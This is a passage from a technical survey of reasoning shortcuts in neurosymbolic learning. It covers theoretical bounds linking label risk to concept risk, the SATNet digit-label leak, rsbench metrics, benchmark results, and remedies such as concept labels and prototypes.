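As the label risk goes to zero, so does the concept risk, at a rate of at most the k-th root.

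The root is unavoidable in general. Suppose an alarm should sound exactly when the images from two cameras both show a pedestrian. Each image independently has a 1% chance of showing one, and the detector the cameras share never reports any. The detector gets 1% of the concepts wrong, but the alarm fails only when both images show a pedestrian, or once in 10,000 cases. The concept risk is therefore the square root of the label risk. With k cameras, it would be the k-th root.

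This detector misses every pedestrian, but its concept risk is only 1% because concept risk is an average. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, 2025) studies such differences in error between classes. A developer who cares about a rare concept needs to know the error rate for that concept as well as the overall rate.

### Why addition has a better guarantee

For two digits, the bound is R_C ≤ √(90 · R_Y), where R_C is the concept error and R_Y is the label error. A label error of 1% therefore guarantees only that the concept error is at most about 95%. For the bound to guarantee a concept error below 1%, the label error would have to be about one in a million.

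Addition has a stronger property, which is that changing one digit and keeping the others always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues call a rule *1-unambiguous* if it has this property for at least one position, and prove that label risk then bounds concept risk linearly instead of through a root.

With two digits, the sum is wrong whenever the extractor misreads exactly one of them. This happens with probability 2 · R_C · (1 − R_C), where R_C is the concept error, so this probability cannot exceed the label error. If the label error is 1%, the concept error must be either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The root bound of 95% excludes the second case. A developer who measures 99% accuracy on random sums can therefore conclude that the shared extractor reads at least 99.4% of the digits correctly.

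Multiplication is k-unambiguous but not 1-unambiguous, because 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are both 0. It therefore only has the weaker guarantee.

These bounds use the true label risk, which developers have to estimate from a finite sample. Wang and colleagues also calculate how many training examples are enough. Suppose some network in the chosen family fits all labels, and training finds one with no errors on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its concept risk is below ε if the number of examples is at least

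C₀ · m^(2k−2) / ε^k · ( d · log(6mkd) · log(m^(2k−2) / ε^k) + log(1/δ) )

C₀ is a universal constant and d is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how flexibly the network family can assign classes to inputs. The first fraction matters most. For a target of 1% concept error, it is 100 / 0.0001, or one million, with two digits and 10¹⁴ with four. If the rule is also 1-unambiguous, the fraction becomes 1/ε, or 100, and k enters only through a logarithm. This smaller fraction fits the experiments better. Wang and colleagues found digit accuracies above 98%, even with ten digits per sum, when the systems were given the weights in a weighted sum of digits.

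### Which tuples have to occur

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the inputs are independent. Under this assumption, if a digit makes up a tenth of all images, pairs in which both images show that digit make up a hundredth of all pairs. Every digit that occurs therefore also occurs paired with itself, and the proof relies on these pairs.

The toy task has no identical pairs. It uses addition and a shared reader, but 60 readings still fit because its pairs were not drawn at random. MNIST-EvenOdd, which never adds an even digit to an odd one, has 36 fitting maps for the same reason. Developers therefore have to check which combinations the training set contains, as well as whether the rule is k-unambiguous.

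He and Li criticise this reliance on repeated values because real rules often combine different kinds of facts. In the driving rule, one input is a pedestrian and the other is a traffic light, so a tuple cannot consist of one repeated value.

Wang and colleagues extend the result to several extractors, but they need a further assumption. Suppose the left image always shows a 1 and the right image always shows a 7. If the left extractor outputs 7 and the right one outputs 1, the sum is still 8, although both extractors are always wrong. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each extractor has an error rate below some constant R < 1. They call the assumption mild and suggest that a small set of directly labelled inputs could justify it. It could, but the developer would then need some concept labels.

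The condition on the rule also changes. One of their tasks combines digit images with an image of a plus or multiplication sign. If every digit is a 2, the label does not determine the sign, since 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. The task meets the condition if the digits run from 3 to 9.

### Learning as a constraint problem

He and Li replace the condition on identical tuples with a check of the whole task. They assume the network already groups the inputs correctly, so two images get the same output exactly when they have the same true concept. The network might classify every 4 as a 5, but it can't classify different images of a 4 as different concepts, or a 4 and a 5 as the same concept. Learning then only has to match each group with a concept.

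This matching is the *derived constraint satisfaction problem*, which has one variable for each group and one constraint for each training example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* later used the same translation to certify individual tasks.

He and Li prove that, under their assumptions, a task is learnable if and only if this problem has a unique solution. They also assume that the number of possible concept combinations |B| is finite and that each has a probability of at least κ. The required number of examples is then

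N > (1/κ) · log(|B| / ε)

The formula gives enough examples for every combination to appear with high probability. The probability that a particular combination is still missing after N examples is at most (1 − κ)^N, which is less than e^(−κN). The probability that any of them is missing is therefore at most |B| · e^(−κN), and the formula chooses N to make this less than ε. Once all combinations have appeared, only the correct names fit. For 100 equally common digit pairs and ε = 0.01, this takes 100 · ln 10,000, or about 921 examples. The formula doesn't include the network's flexibility, because the assumption about groups already covers how the network handles images.

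If there are several solutions, more data will not determine which one is correct. For this case, He and Li define the *disagreement* d as the number of concept values that do not have the same name in every solution. The average error over all solutions is at most d/L, where L is the total number of concept values.

Addition modulo some number, where the label is only the remainder of the sum, shows why the number of solutions can mislead:

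| Label | Solutions | Values in dispute | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum modulo 9 | 2 | 0 and 9 | 0.2 |
| sum modulo 8 | 4 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 0.4 |
| sum modulo 10 | 2 | all ten | 1 |

Modulo 8, the network can swap 0 with 8 and 1 with 9, but it reads the other six digits correctly in every solution. There are only two solutions modulo 10, but the unintended one shifts every digit by five places and so gets them all wrong.

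The bound relies on the unstated assumption that all values are equally common. Suppose the label is the sum modulo 9, and 60% of the images show a 0 or a 9. The unintended solution then gets 60% of the images wrong, so the average error over both solutions is 30%, above the stated limit of 20%. This average also treats every solution as equally likely, although training may favour some of them.

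### What the trained networks did

He and Li tested the theory on images of digits, Japanese characters and everyday objects, with five runs per experiment. Ordinary addition and multiplication have unique solutions, and training on their labels also produced accurate concepts for numbers with one to four digits. On modular addition with high disagreement, concept accuracy stayed low as the sample grew.

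The detailed results cast doubt on the assumption about groups. Labels modulo 2 show only whether the sum is odd, and 28,800 one-to-one maps fit them. The trained network learned none of these maps. It read nearly every odd digit as 0 and nearly every even digit other than 2 as 9, merging digits that the theory requires it to keep distinct. It read 83% of the 2s correctly, which caused label errors because it had reversed odd and even for the other digits.

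The experiments on combined tasks support the theory better. When a network has to predict the sum modulo 3 and modulo 4, the two labels together determine the sum modulo 12, and only the correct map fits. The trained network recognised each digit with 94% to 99% accuracy, although neither label would have been enough alone. Sums modulo 2 and modulo 3 only determine the sum modulo 6, which leaves 16 solutions that agree on 4 and 5 but disagree on the other eight digits. The network trained on these labels recognised about half of the digits. It also misread around 40% of the 4s and 5s, so it had not fully learned even the digits that the labels determine.

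BDD-OIA has 74,240 solutions, which disagree on 15 concepts. He and Li report that abductive learning reached 75% accuracy on the labels and 67% on the concepts, while a newer variant reached 61% on the labels and 88% on the concepts. DeepProbLog reached 45% on the labels and 0% on the concepts. None of these systems came close to fitting the labels, so the results barely test a theorem about optimal solutions.

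### Comparing the assumptions

The three analyses reach different verdicts partly because they allow different networks and data:

| | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | He and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | any mapping; smoothed or pretrained for the upper limits | one shared extractor | groups inputs correctly, but may misname the groups |
| Data | only the frequency of each label matters | inputs are independent and follow the same distribution | every possible combination has a probability of at least κ |
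| Condition | each label leaves one concept vector | identical tuples have different labels | only one assignment of names fits |
| If it holds | no gap between label risk and concept risk | label risk bounds concept risk | concept risk vanishes with enough data |

*Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees* (2024) also offers a criterion for successful learning. He and Li object that applying it requires full knowledge of how often each sequence of concepts occurs, which developers seldom have.

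Counting fitting maps for a shared reader shows where the conditions of Wang and colleagues and of He and Li differ:

| Task | Identical pairs have different labels | All identical pairs occur | One-to-one maps that fit | All maps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition, all pairs | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, all pairs | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| sums modulo 3 and 4 together, all pairs | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
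| MNIST-Half | yes | no | 1 | 3 |

The combined modular task fails Wang and colleagues' condition because 0 + 0 and 6 + 6 leave the same remainders. If the data contained only zeros, a network could read them all as sixes and still get every label right. Wang and colleagues require the guarantee to hold for every distribution of digits, including this one. When the data contains all pairs, the other pairs rule out this mistake, and He and Li's network did learn the digits.

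MNIST-Half shows that a task can be learnable by He and Li's criterion even though networks trained on it learn the wrong concepts. It meets the criterion only because the criterion leaves out the two maps that merge digits, and He and Li's own networks did merge digits.

Even a valid guarantee covers only data like the training data, but the network's structure can partly make up for missing combinations. A shared reader that has learned to recognise 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the toy task's four sums will also read a 4 next to a 2 correctly, although that pair was not in the training data. A network that receives both images at once could read all four training pairs correctly and still misread this one.

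## Which concepts trained systems learn in practice

Even when 27 concept mappings fit the driving rule, a network can learn the correct one every time if gradient descent happens to favour it. Counting the mappings therefore doesn't show which one a network will learn. To find out, researchers have to train systems on task labels alone and then compare the learned concepts with annotations kept out of training, though keeping them out can be difficult.

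### SATNet and the leaked digit labels

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues trace the first observations of reasoning shortcuts to early work on SATNet and on DeepProbLog, whose standard task is digit addition. At first, researchers mostly treated bad concepts as a training problem and used heuristics to counter them, such as a penalty that pushes the network in DeepProbLog to use all concept values equally often.

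SATNet, published in 2019, is a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its best-known result was on visual Sudoku, where the input is 81 images of handwritten digits, with a 0 for each empty cell, and the output is the completed grid. An ordinary image network reads the digits and passes its predictions to SATNet. After training on 9,000 puzzles, the original system solved 63.2% of the test puzzles, not far below the estimated ceiling of about 75%. That ceiling is the chance that a classifier with 99.2% accuracy reads all of a puzzle's roughly 36 given digits correctly. The image network seemed to have learned to recognise digits from solved puzzles alone.

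*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that the code had accidentally supplied the digit labels. The training loss covered the whole completed grid, including the cells given at the start. This is harmless when the puzzle consists of symbols, because SATNet copies the given cells to its output and they always match the answer. When the puzzle consists of images, SATNet copies the digit classifier's guess for each given cell. The loss then compares each guess with the correct digit, so the classifier receives ordinary supervised training.

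Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and trained the system ten times. It solved 0% of the visual puzzles, even in the training set, and the network never recognised digits better than chance. The same change made no difference on symbolic Sudoku. When the loss included these leaked labels, eight of ten runs still failed completely. In the other two, the network learned the digits while puzzle accuracy was still zero, and SATNet learned to solve the puzzles afterwards.

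Without the leak, SATNet did not learn a reasoning shortcut, because a shortcut gets the labels right. It failed to fit the labels at all. The same thing happened on a much easier test, in which SATNet only had to learn which of ten outputs belongs to which digit. When the image network and SATNet had the same learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs ended near chance. When the image network learned a hundred times more slowly, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96%. A low concept score can therefore have two quite different causes, and only the label score can separate them. (Later, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, reached full accuracy without leaked labels by pre-training the image network.)

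### Measuring concept quality

*Concept accuracy* is the share of concept values that the network predicts correctly. It is a poor measure for rare concepts, as with the camera detector that missed every pedestrian but got 99% of the concepts right. Most studies therefore use the F₁ score,

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of reported pedestrians that are real and R is the share of real pedestrians that the network reports. The detector that never reports a pedestrian scores 0. The *macro* F₁ averages the scores of all values, so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

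A *concept confusion matrix* C shows what kind of mistake the network makes. The entry C_ij, in row i and column j, is the share of inputs with true value i that the network reads as j. If the network makes no mistakes, only the diagonal entries are nonzero. In a renaming, each row has its one nonzero entry in a different column, and some of these entries are off the diagonal. In a collapse, several rows have their nonzero entry in the same column.

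Bortolotti and colleagues condense this matrix into a *collapse score*, which their benchmark suite rsbench computes automatically:

Cls(C) = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of values and p is the number of columns with at least one entry above zero, which is the number of values the network ever outputs. For example, pedestrian and red light have four combinations. A network that swaps the two concepts gets two combinations right, and so does a network that reports "red light only" in every stopping situation. The first has a collapse score of 0, while the second has a score of 0.5 because it outputs only two of the four combinations.

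A collapse score of 0 is no evidence that the concepts are correct, since every such swap scores 0. The score also fails to detect a near-total collapse if the network occasionally outputs the other values. This seems to have happened in an rsbench task about whether two equations between handwritten digits hold. DeepProbLog's concept accuracy was 11% and its macro F₁ was 3%. Guessing evenly among ten digits would give about 10% for both, while always predicting the same digit would give 10% accuracy and a macro F₁ of 2%. The network must therefore have predicted very few digits nearly all the time, but its collapse score was 0.01. A plain neural network with almost the same accuracy and F₁ had a collapse score of 0.80.

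The opposite error is also possible, where the score is above zero even though the network has merged nothing. This can happen when some values are missing from the test data, because rsbench sets m to the number of values that occur either as true values or as predictions. The toy reading that maps 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 4, 1, 3 and 6 loses no information, but m is six and the network outputs only four values, so the score is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. A map that merges nothing outputs as many values as there are true ones, which is at least half of m, so only a score above 0.5 proves that the network has merged values.

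### Training with every combination in the data

The cleanest test of whether training finds shortcuts uses complete data and systems that fit the labels almost perfectly. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues ran such a test on the parity of three bits and on digit addition. They kept training new systems from different random starting points until 30 of each kind had nearly reached the best possible score, then checked how many had learned a shortcut:

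| System | Parity of three bits | Digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |

In the parity task, the network received the true bits as input and only had to pass them on unchanged, but no system did so in any run.

For addition, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps fit the labels when the network sees both images at once. Choosing among them at random would practically never produce the intended map, but about one in six runs with the Semantic Loss found it. Training is therefore biased toward some maps, but not strongly enough for a developer to rely on it to find the intended one.

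None of the runs learned a shortcut on either task when the systems had to process each bit or digit separately. This agrees with the counts, since only the intended map fits the complete data for both tasks when the same reader handles every input.

### Label scores and concept scores side by side

Other benchmarks leave shortcuts open even to networks that read each object separately. MNIST-EvenOdd does this by never adding an even digit to an odd one. In the Kandinsky task, each input consists of three images with three coloured shapes each, and the label depends on whether the images share a pattern, such as all having exactly two shapes of the same colour. SDD-OIA consists of computer-generated traffic scenes with the 21 concepts and four actions of BDD-OIA. The following scores are averages over ten runs without any concept labels, in percent except for the collapse score:

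| Task | Source | System | Label F₁ | Concept F₁ | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | not given |
| | | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | not given |
| | | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | not given |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024 | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 0.61 |
| | | Logic Tensor Networks | 66 | 5 | 0.70 |
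| Kandinsky | Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024 | DeepProbLog | 87 | 25 | 0.69 |
| | | Logic Tensor Networks | 77 | 35 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA | Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024 | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 0.86 |
| | | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 0.81 |
| BDD-OIA | Marconato and colleagues, 2023 | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 | not given |

In the first rows, the Semantic Loss gets nearly every sum right but nearly every digit wrong. These numbers also depend heavily on the implementation. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the label score for Logic Tensor Networks is 98 in one study and 66 in the other.

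On BDD-OIA, a DeepProbLog system whose concept extractor was trained on the full concept annotations and then frozen scored 60.3 on the concepts. About 20 points of the shortfall from 100 in the system trained without concept labels are therefore due to the missing labels, and the rest to the difficulty of the images and the quality of the annotations. The system with the frozen extractor scored only 64.8 on the actions, compared with 71.4 for the other, so a developer who compared the two by their driving decisions would choose the one with worse concepts.

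In both studies, the researchers chose learning rates and other settings in roughly this way, using the label score on held-out data. A company without concept annotations would have to do the same.

CLEVR, a well-known collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, usually comes with labels for every object, which hides any shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore include a variant called CLE4EVR in rsbench, where the label depends on whether two objects have the same shape and the same colour. Their comparison of trained systems leaves it out, but the rule alone shows that there is a problem. If a network consistently calls red objects blue and blue objects red, every pair that matched still matches. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are about 1.3 × 10¹³ such renamings, and complete data would not exclude any of them. (The rsbench paper mentions only exchanges between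 objects as a remaining shortcut in this case.)

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested networks without symbolic rules, including one built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model. It reached a label score of 99 and a concept score of 32 on the Kandinsky task. The concept score is less reliable than the others because such a network has no concept outputs. The researchers instead used TCAV, which trains a simple linear classifier to find each concept in the network's internal activations. They warn that TCAV can give misleading results about what a network has learned, even if the linear classifier works well on new data.

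### Baselines from 2026

Newer implementations have not closed the gap. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, ran DeepProbLog and a semantic probabilistic layer, which also computes exact label probabilities, as baselines for a method of their own. Each score is again an average over ten runs, and the last row of each task shows a system trained with full concept labels:

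| Task | System | Label accuracy | Concept F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 27.8 |
| | semantic probabilistic layer | 100.0 | 27.2 |
| | full concept labels | 100.0 | 70.3 |
| Digit addition | DeepProbLog | 52.6 | 21.5 |
| | semantic probabilistic layer | 98.5 | 21.3 |
| | full concept labels | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | DeepProbLog | 76.6 | 30.9 |
| | semantic probabilistic layer | 76.6 | 27.9 |
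| | full concept labels | 77.0 | 45.6 |

In the BDD-OIA experiment, the 21 concepts were merged into six, and the model predicted only whether the car should stop. Label accuracy was almost useless for judging the concepts. A faulty variant of the paper's own method still reached 76.6% label accuracy with a concept score of 11.3, a quarter of the score achieved with full concept labels.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also tested several systems on MNIST-Half, whose training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. They report only digit accuracy, averaged over ten runs:

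| System | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% |
| their own matrix-based method | 41.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% |
| DeepStochLog | 0.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% |

They attribute the low scores to shortcuts, but shortcuts can explain only the first two. Every map that fits the four sums reads 0 and 1 correctly, and these digits make up about 41% of the test images. A network that has learned either of the two collapses described earlier gets 2, 3 and 4 wrong, so it scores 41.1%. A score of 19.1% equals the share of zeros alone, so a network with that score does not recognise 1 and cannot fit 0 + 1 = 1. A network with 0.2% accuracy does not fit 0 + 0 = 0 either. These lower-scoring systems failed to learn the task, as SATNet did. Song and Hoehndorf's version of DeepProbLog fitted all the labels, so the failure probably comes from the implementation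 or the short training (five epochs).

### The random starting point

A network's random initial weights can alone determine which concepts it learns. Across runs on BDD-OIA, the standard deviation of DeepProbLog's score was 0.1 points for labels but 6.2 for concepts. On a logic task with three binary digits, Song and Hoehndorf found label accuracies of almost 100% but a concept score of 78, with a standard deviation of 20.

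The training gradient helps explain this. In the driving example, it is larger for whichever concept already has the higher probability. If a new network happens to give "red light" a slightly higher probability than "pedestrian" for images of pedestrians, training on the label "stop" widens the gap. Song and Hoehndorf cite a related result by van Krieken and colleagues for systems that predict their concepts independently. The best solutions of these systems form separate flat regions, so a network that reaches one has no gradient leading it to another.

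An rsbench experiment on the parity of four bits is consistent with this. In five runs, DeepProbLog predicted 99% of the labels and 51% of the bits correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that training favors neither the intended map nor the shortcut. But there are several shortcuts. A network with a separate reader for each bit can reverse none, two or all four of the bits, which gives 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 fitting maps. The six that reverse two bits get exactly half of the bits right. Bit accuracy varied by only six points between runs, so the network probably learned one of these six every time, which is not surprising if training selects among the eight at random.

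### A tendency to use few values

Random choice among the possible readings does not explain the results on MNIST-EvenOdd. Six readings fit the even digits and six fit the odd ones. In each group, one reading is correct and the other five get every digit wrong. If a single run had learned the correct reading for one group, its concept score would have been about 50, and the average over ten runs about 5. Marconato and colleagues measured averages of 0.2 with the Semantic Loss and 0.3 with Logic Tensor Networks, so none of the 20 runs learned the correct reading for either group. If all readings were equally likely, the probability of this would be (5/6)⁴⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

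The collapse scores suggest that the networks instead learn maps that use few digits. The 36 fitting maps use an average of 6.2 different digits, which corresponds to a collapse score of 0.38. Bortolotti and colleagues measured 0.61 for DeepProbLog, or about four digits, and 0.70 for Logic Tensor Networks, or about three. Only eight of the 36 maps use four digits or fewer, and none uses fewer than three. The comparison is less exact for Logic Tensor Networks, which did not fit all the labels in this experiment. The researchers measured these scores even though they had added a penalty against using few values.

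One of the maps that use only three digits sends 0 and 6 to 3, 2 and 8 to 5, and 4 to 7. For two of the four even sums, 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, it sends both digits to half the sum, which may be why networks learn it. Early in training, a network can't distinguish a 0 from a 6, so it has to give both images the same answer, and 3 is the only shared answer that fits a sum of 6. Once the network predicts the labels correctly, nothing in the training objective rewards separating the two digits. Nobody has tested this explanation on MNIST-EvenOdd, but similar merging occurs on BDD-OIA, a driving dataset. The confusion matrices in the 2023 study show that for some actions, DeepProbLog maps all true concept combinations to a single one.

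Takemura and Inoue give another example of a network that can satisfy a rule without learning the intended concept. They trained digit classifiers with labels for every digit except 6. For 6, they supplied only the rule that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise 6s, or by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. The network trained with the Semantic Loss never classified an upside-down 6 in the test set as a 9, and it recognised none of the 6s. DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised none, whereas DeepStochLog recognised 98% of them.

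### Errors that the rule makes cheap

Some digits can be harder to learn than others even if all of them are equally common and only the intended map fits. Tsamoura, Wang and Roth, in their 2025 study of learning imbalances, trace such differences to the rule itself. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits and one shared reader processes both images. If all 100 pairs are in the data, pairs of equal digits rule out every unintended map. But a reader that isn't quite perfect pays very different prices for its mistakes:

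| Mistake | Wrong labels, larger digit | Wrong labels, sum |
|---|---|---|
| reads every 0 as 1 | 1% | 19% |
| reads every 3 as 2 | 7% | 19% |
| reads every 6 as 5 | 13% | 19% |
| reads every 9 as 8 | 19% | 19% |

When the label is the larger of two digits, a 0 affects it only if the other digit is also 0, which happens in one pair out of 100. A system can therefore predict 99% of the labels correctly without recognising any 0s. A 9 always determines the label, so every 9 gives the network a training signal. If the label is instead the sum of the digits, every digit affects it equally.

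The driving rule has the same weakness, because a pedestrian changes the label only if the light isn't red. Suppose 1% of the images show a pedestrian, and 90% of those also show a red light. A network that never reports pedestrians then gets only 0.1% of the labels wrong. These errors mean that it isn't a reasoning shortcut, but a developer would hardly notice them among the system's other errors.

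### How closely the benchmarks resemble deployed systems

The failure rates in these studies do not show how often shortcuts occur in practice. The tasks in rsbench were deliberately chosen to have shortcuts, and most of the inputs are small images of single digits or simple shapes in known positions. Takemura and Inoue caution that their findings on MNIST may not carry over to real-world vision.

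BDD-OIA comes closest to a real application, with about 16,000 training frames from dashcams. But each example is a single frame instead of a video, and the networks in these studies are small. In the 2023 and 2026 experiments, the driving decisions were far too inaccurate for real driving, even when the system had full concept labels. The concept errors on BDD-OIA are therefore a mixture of shortcuts and ordinary mistakes, and nobody has measured the proportion of each in a system that drives well.

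Real tasks may well be worse than the benchmarks in some respects, because they tend to have more concepts and more gaps in their data, and both increase the number of concept mappings that fit the labels. But a company that already trains its pedestrian detector on labelled images does not depend on "stop" and "go" to teach the network what a pedestrian is. The benchmark results apply most directly to concepts that nobody has labelled, and developers cannot compute the concept scores in the tables above for those concepts.

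## Supplying the information that task labels lack

The training sums in MNIST-EvenOdd are consistent with 36 mappings from digit images to values, and trained networks tend to learn mappings that use few values. Adding rules or tasks can rule out some of these mappings. Developers can also change the training signal without changing the task, by labelling some of the concepts or adding a loss that penalizes certain mappings.

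### Labelling the concepts

*Concept supervision* adds the loss −log p(cᵢ = gᵢ | x) for each concept i that has a label. Suppose annotators label a set of concepts I on every image whose true combination is in a set S. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that the number of deterministic maps that fit these concept labels is

Σ_α 1[αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every g in S and every i in I]

If the labels cover every concept and every combination, only the identity remains.

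Partial concept labels help little when the network can learn any map. For the driving rule, 27 maps fit the task labels. Concept labels on all images of a lone pedestrian fix one row of the table and leave 3 · 3 = 9 maps. Adding labels on lone red lights leaves three, and adding labels on images with both leaves one. An "or" rule with k concepts requires labels for 2^k − 1 combinations, or about two million for 21 concepts. If the network can only swap the two concepts, labels on lone pedestrians are enough to rule out the swap. Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend in their overview that developers restrict what the network can learn, for instance by processing each object separately, so that labels carry over from one combination to another.

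The formula also assumes that every image of a labelled combination has a label. If only some do, a flexible network can memorise the labelled images and keep its shortcut on the rest.

In the 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its driving-action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The concepts for left turns still collapsed because the system learned from the faulty annotations mentioned earlier.

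### How many labels are enough in practice

Far fewer labels can suffice if the network has a suitable structure. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, trained a network on 70,000 computer-generated scenes from CLEVR. The network divides each scene into objects and predicts the properties of each one. It also has to reconstruct the image, which provides a training signal on the unlabelled scenes. These are its accuracies in percent:

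| Share of scenes with labels | Size | Material | Shape | Colour | All four properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.1 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 21.8 | 11 |
| 5% | 96.1 | 90.4 | 80.8 | 44.5 | 31 |
| 15% | 97.4 | 94.1 | 84.1 | 78.7 | 61 |
| 25% | 97.5 | 93.9 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 63 |
| 100% | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 81 |

The last column is the product of the other four, so it assumes the errors are independent. With 700 labelled scenes, the network usually gets the size right, but it gets all four properties right for only about one object in nine. Its colour accuracy is not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours.

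Tiwari and colleagues trained the perception network separately from reasoning, so task labels did not help train it. They then used its predictions to learn rules from examples. The rule "contains a yellow sphere" could be learned with 1% of the labels. "A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere" required more than 25%, and a rule about a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube required 75%.

### Prototypes

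Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combine task labels with as little as one labelled image per concept value. Their network turns each image into a vector z, its *embedding*. The average embedding of the labelled images of a value c is that value's *prototype* m_c. The network then classifies every image by its distance to the prototypes:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²)

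If the only prototypes near an image are "4", at a squared distance of 1, and "5", at a squared distance of 4, the model assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95 to the image being a 4. Training minimises the usual loss on the task labels. If a value has several labelled images, training also computes the prototype from some of them and checks that the others lie close to it.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the benefit to the gradient of the rule's loss L with respect to the embedding:

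∇_z L = 2 Σ_c (∂L/∂p_c) · p_c · (m_c − Σ_c′ p_c′ m_c′)

Because of the factor p_c, prototypes already close to the image have the most influence on how its embedding moves. An ordinary softmax classifier has the same property, although the paper contrasts this behavior with that of standard networks. Expanding the square gives −‖z − m_c‖² = 2z·m_c − ‖m_c‖² − ‖z‖², and the last term cancels because it is the same for every value, which leaves a linear classifier with weights 2m_c.

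The main difference is that these weights cannot change freely, because they are the embeddings of labelled images. To classify 4s as 5s, the network would have to place the unlabelled 4s near the labelled 5 and away from the labelled 4, although they look more like the 4. The labelled images also help early in training. As we saw, the gradient reinforces whichever concept the network already assigns the highest probability, and a labelled example of each digit makes that concept more likely to be correct.

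The paper's guarantee assumes *separability*, meaning that all images of one value lie closest to the same prototype and different values have different prototypes. A prototype may still have the wrong name. If separability holds, labelling one image of a value rules out as many concept maps as labelling every image of that value. If each value has a labelled image, only the intended map remains.

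The assumption that the images form one cluster per digit excludes every collapse from the outset. One labelled image is then enough to identify the digit for its whole cluster, without using the rules. However, the loss does not force a network to form such clusters.

In the experiments, the digit task had ten labelled images and the Kandinsky task nine. For BDD-OIA, annotators labelled all 21 concepts on 126 frames. The table gives concept F₁ scores in percent, with a comparison in which the researchers pretrained an ordinary network on the same labelled images:

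| Task | System | No concept labels | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| | Semantic Loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Kandinsky | DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| | Semantic Loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

On the two synthetic tasks, the pretrained networks also received more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. Prototypes worked much better than pretraining on handwritten digits, but only slightly better on the uniform shapes and colours of the Kandinsky task.

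The result for real driving scenes is weak. The gain from 8 to 16 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, although the collapse score fell from 0.82 to 0.35. A pedestrian takes up a small part of a frame, so two frames with pedestrians may have little else in common, which makes separability much less plausible than for digits.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also left some values without any labelled image and placed the prototypes for those values at random near the average of the others. In the Kandinsky task, which has three shapes and three colours, DeepProbLog's score dropped from 94 to 65 with one unlabelled value and to 42 with two, even though separability would let the network infer a missing colour by elimination.

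### Searching among the allowed readings

Prototypes also improve methods that search for a concept vector consistent with the label. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (September 2026) introduces Soft-PNet, which stores allowed concept vectors in a cache before training. For each training example, it keeps several candidates that give the correct label and occasionally swaps one for another allowed vector. It weights each candidate by p(c | x)^(1/γ), where p is computed from the distances to the prototypes and γ is a temperature. The network's training target is the weighted average of the candidates.

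Suppose the sum is 10 and only two candidates remain, 4 + 6 with probability 0.3 and 2 + 8 with probability 0.1. At γ = 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the target for the left image assigns probability 0.75 to 4 and 0.25 to 2.

The paper presents this as a replacement for hand-designed losses that express the rules. But when γ = 1 and the candidates include every allowed vector, its gradient equals that of log Σ p(c | x), the objective DeepProbLog already uses. The cache therefore excludes no additional maps, and the information about names comes from the labelled images.

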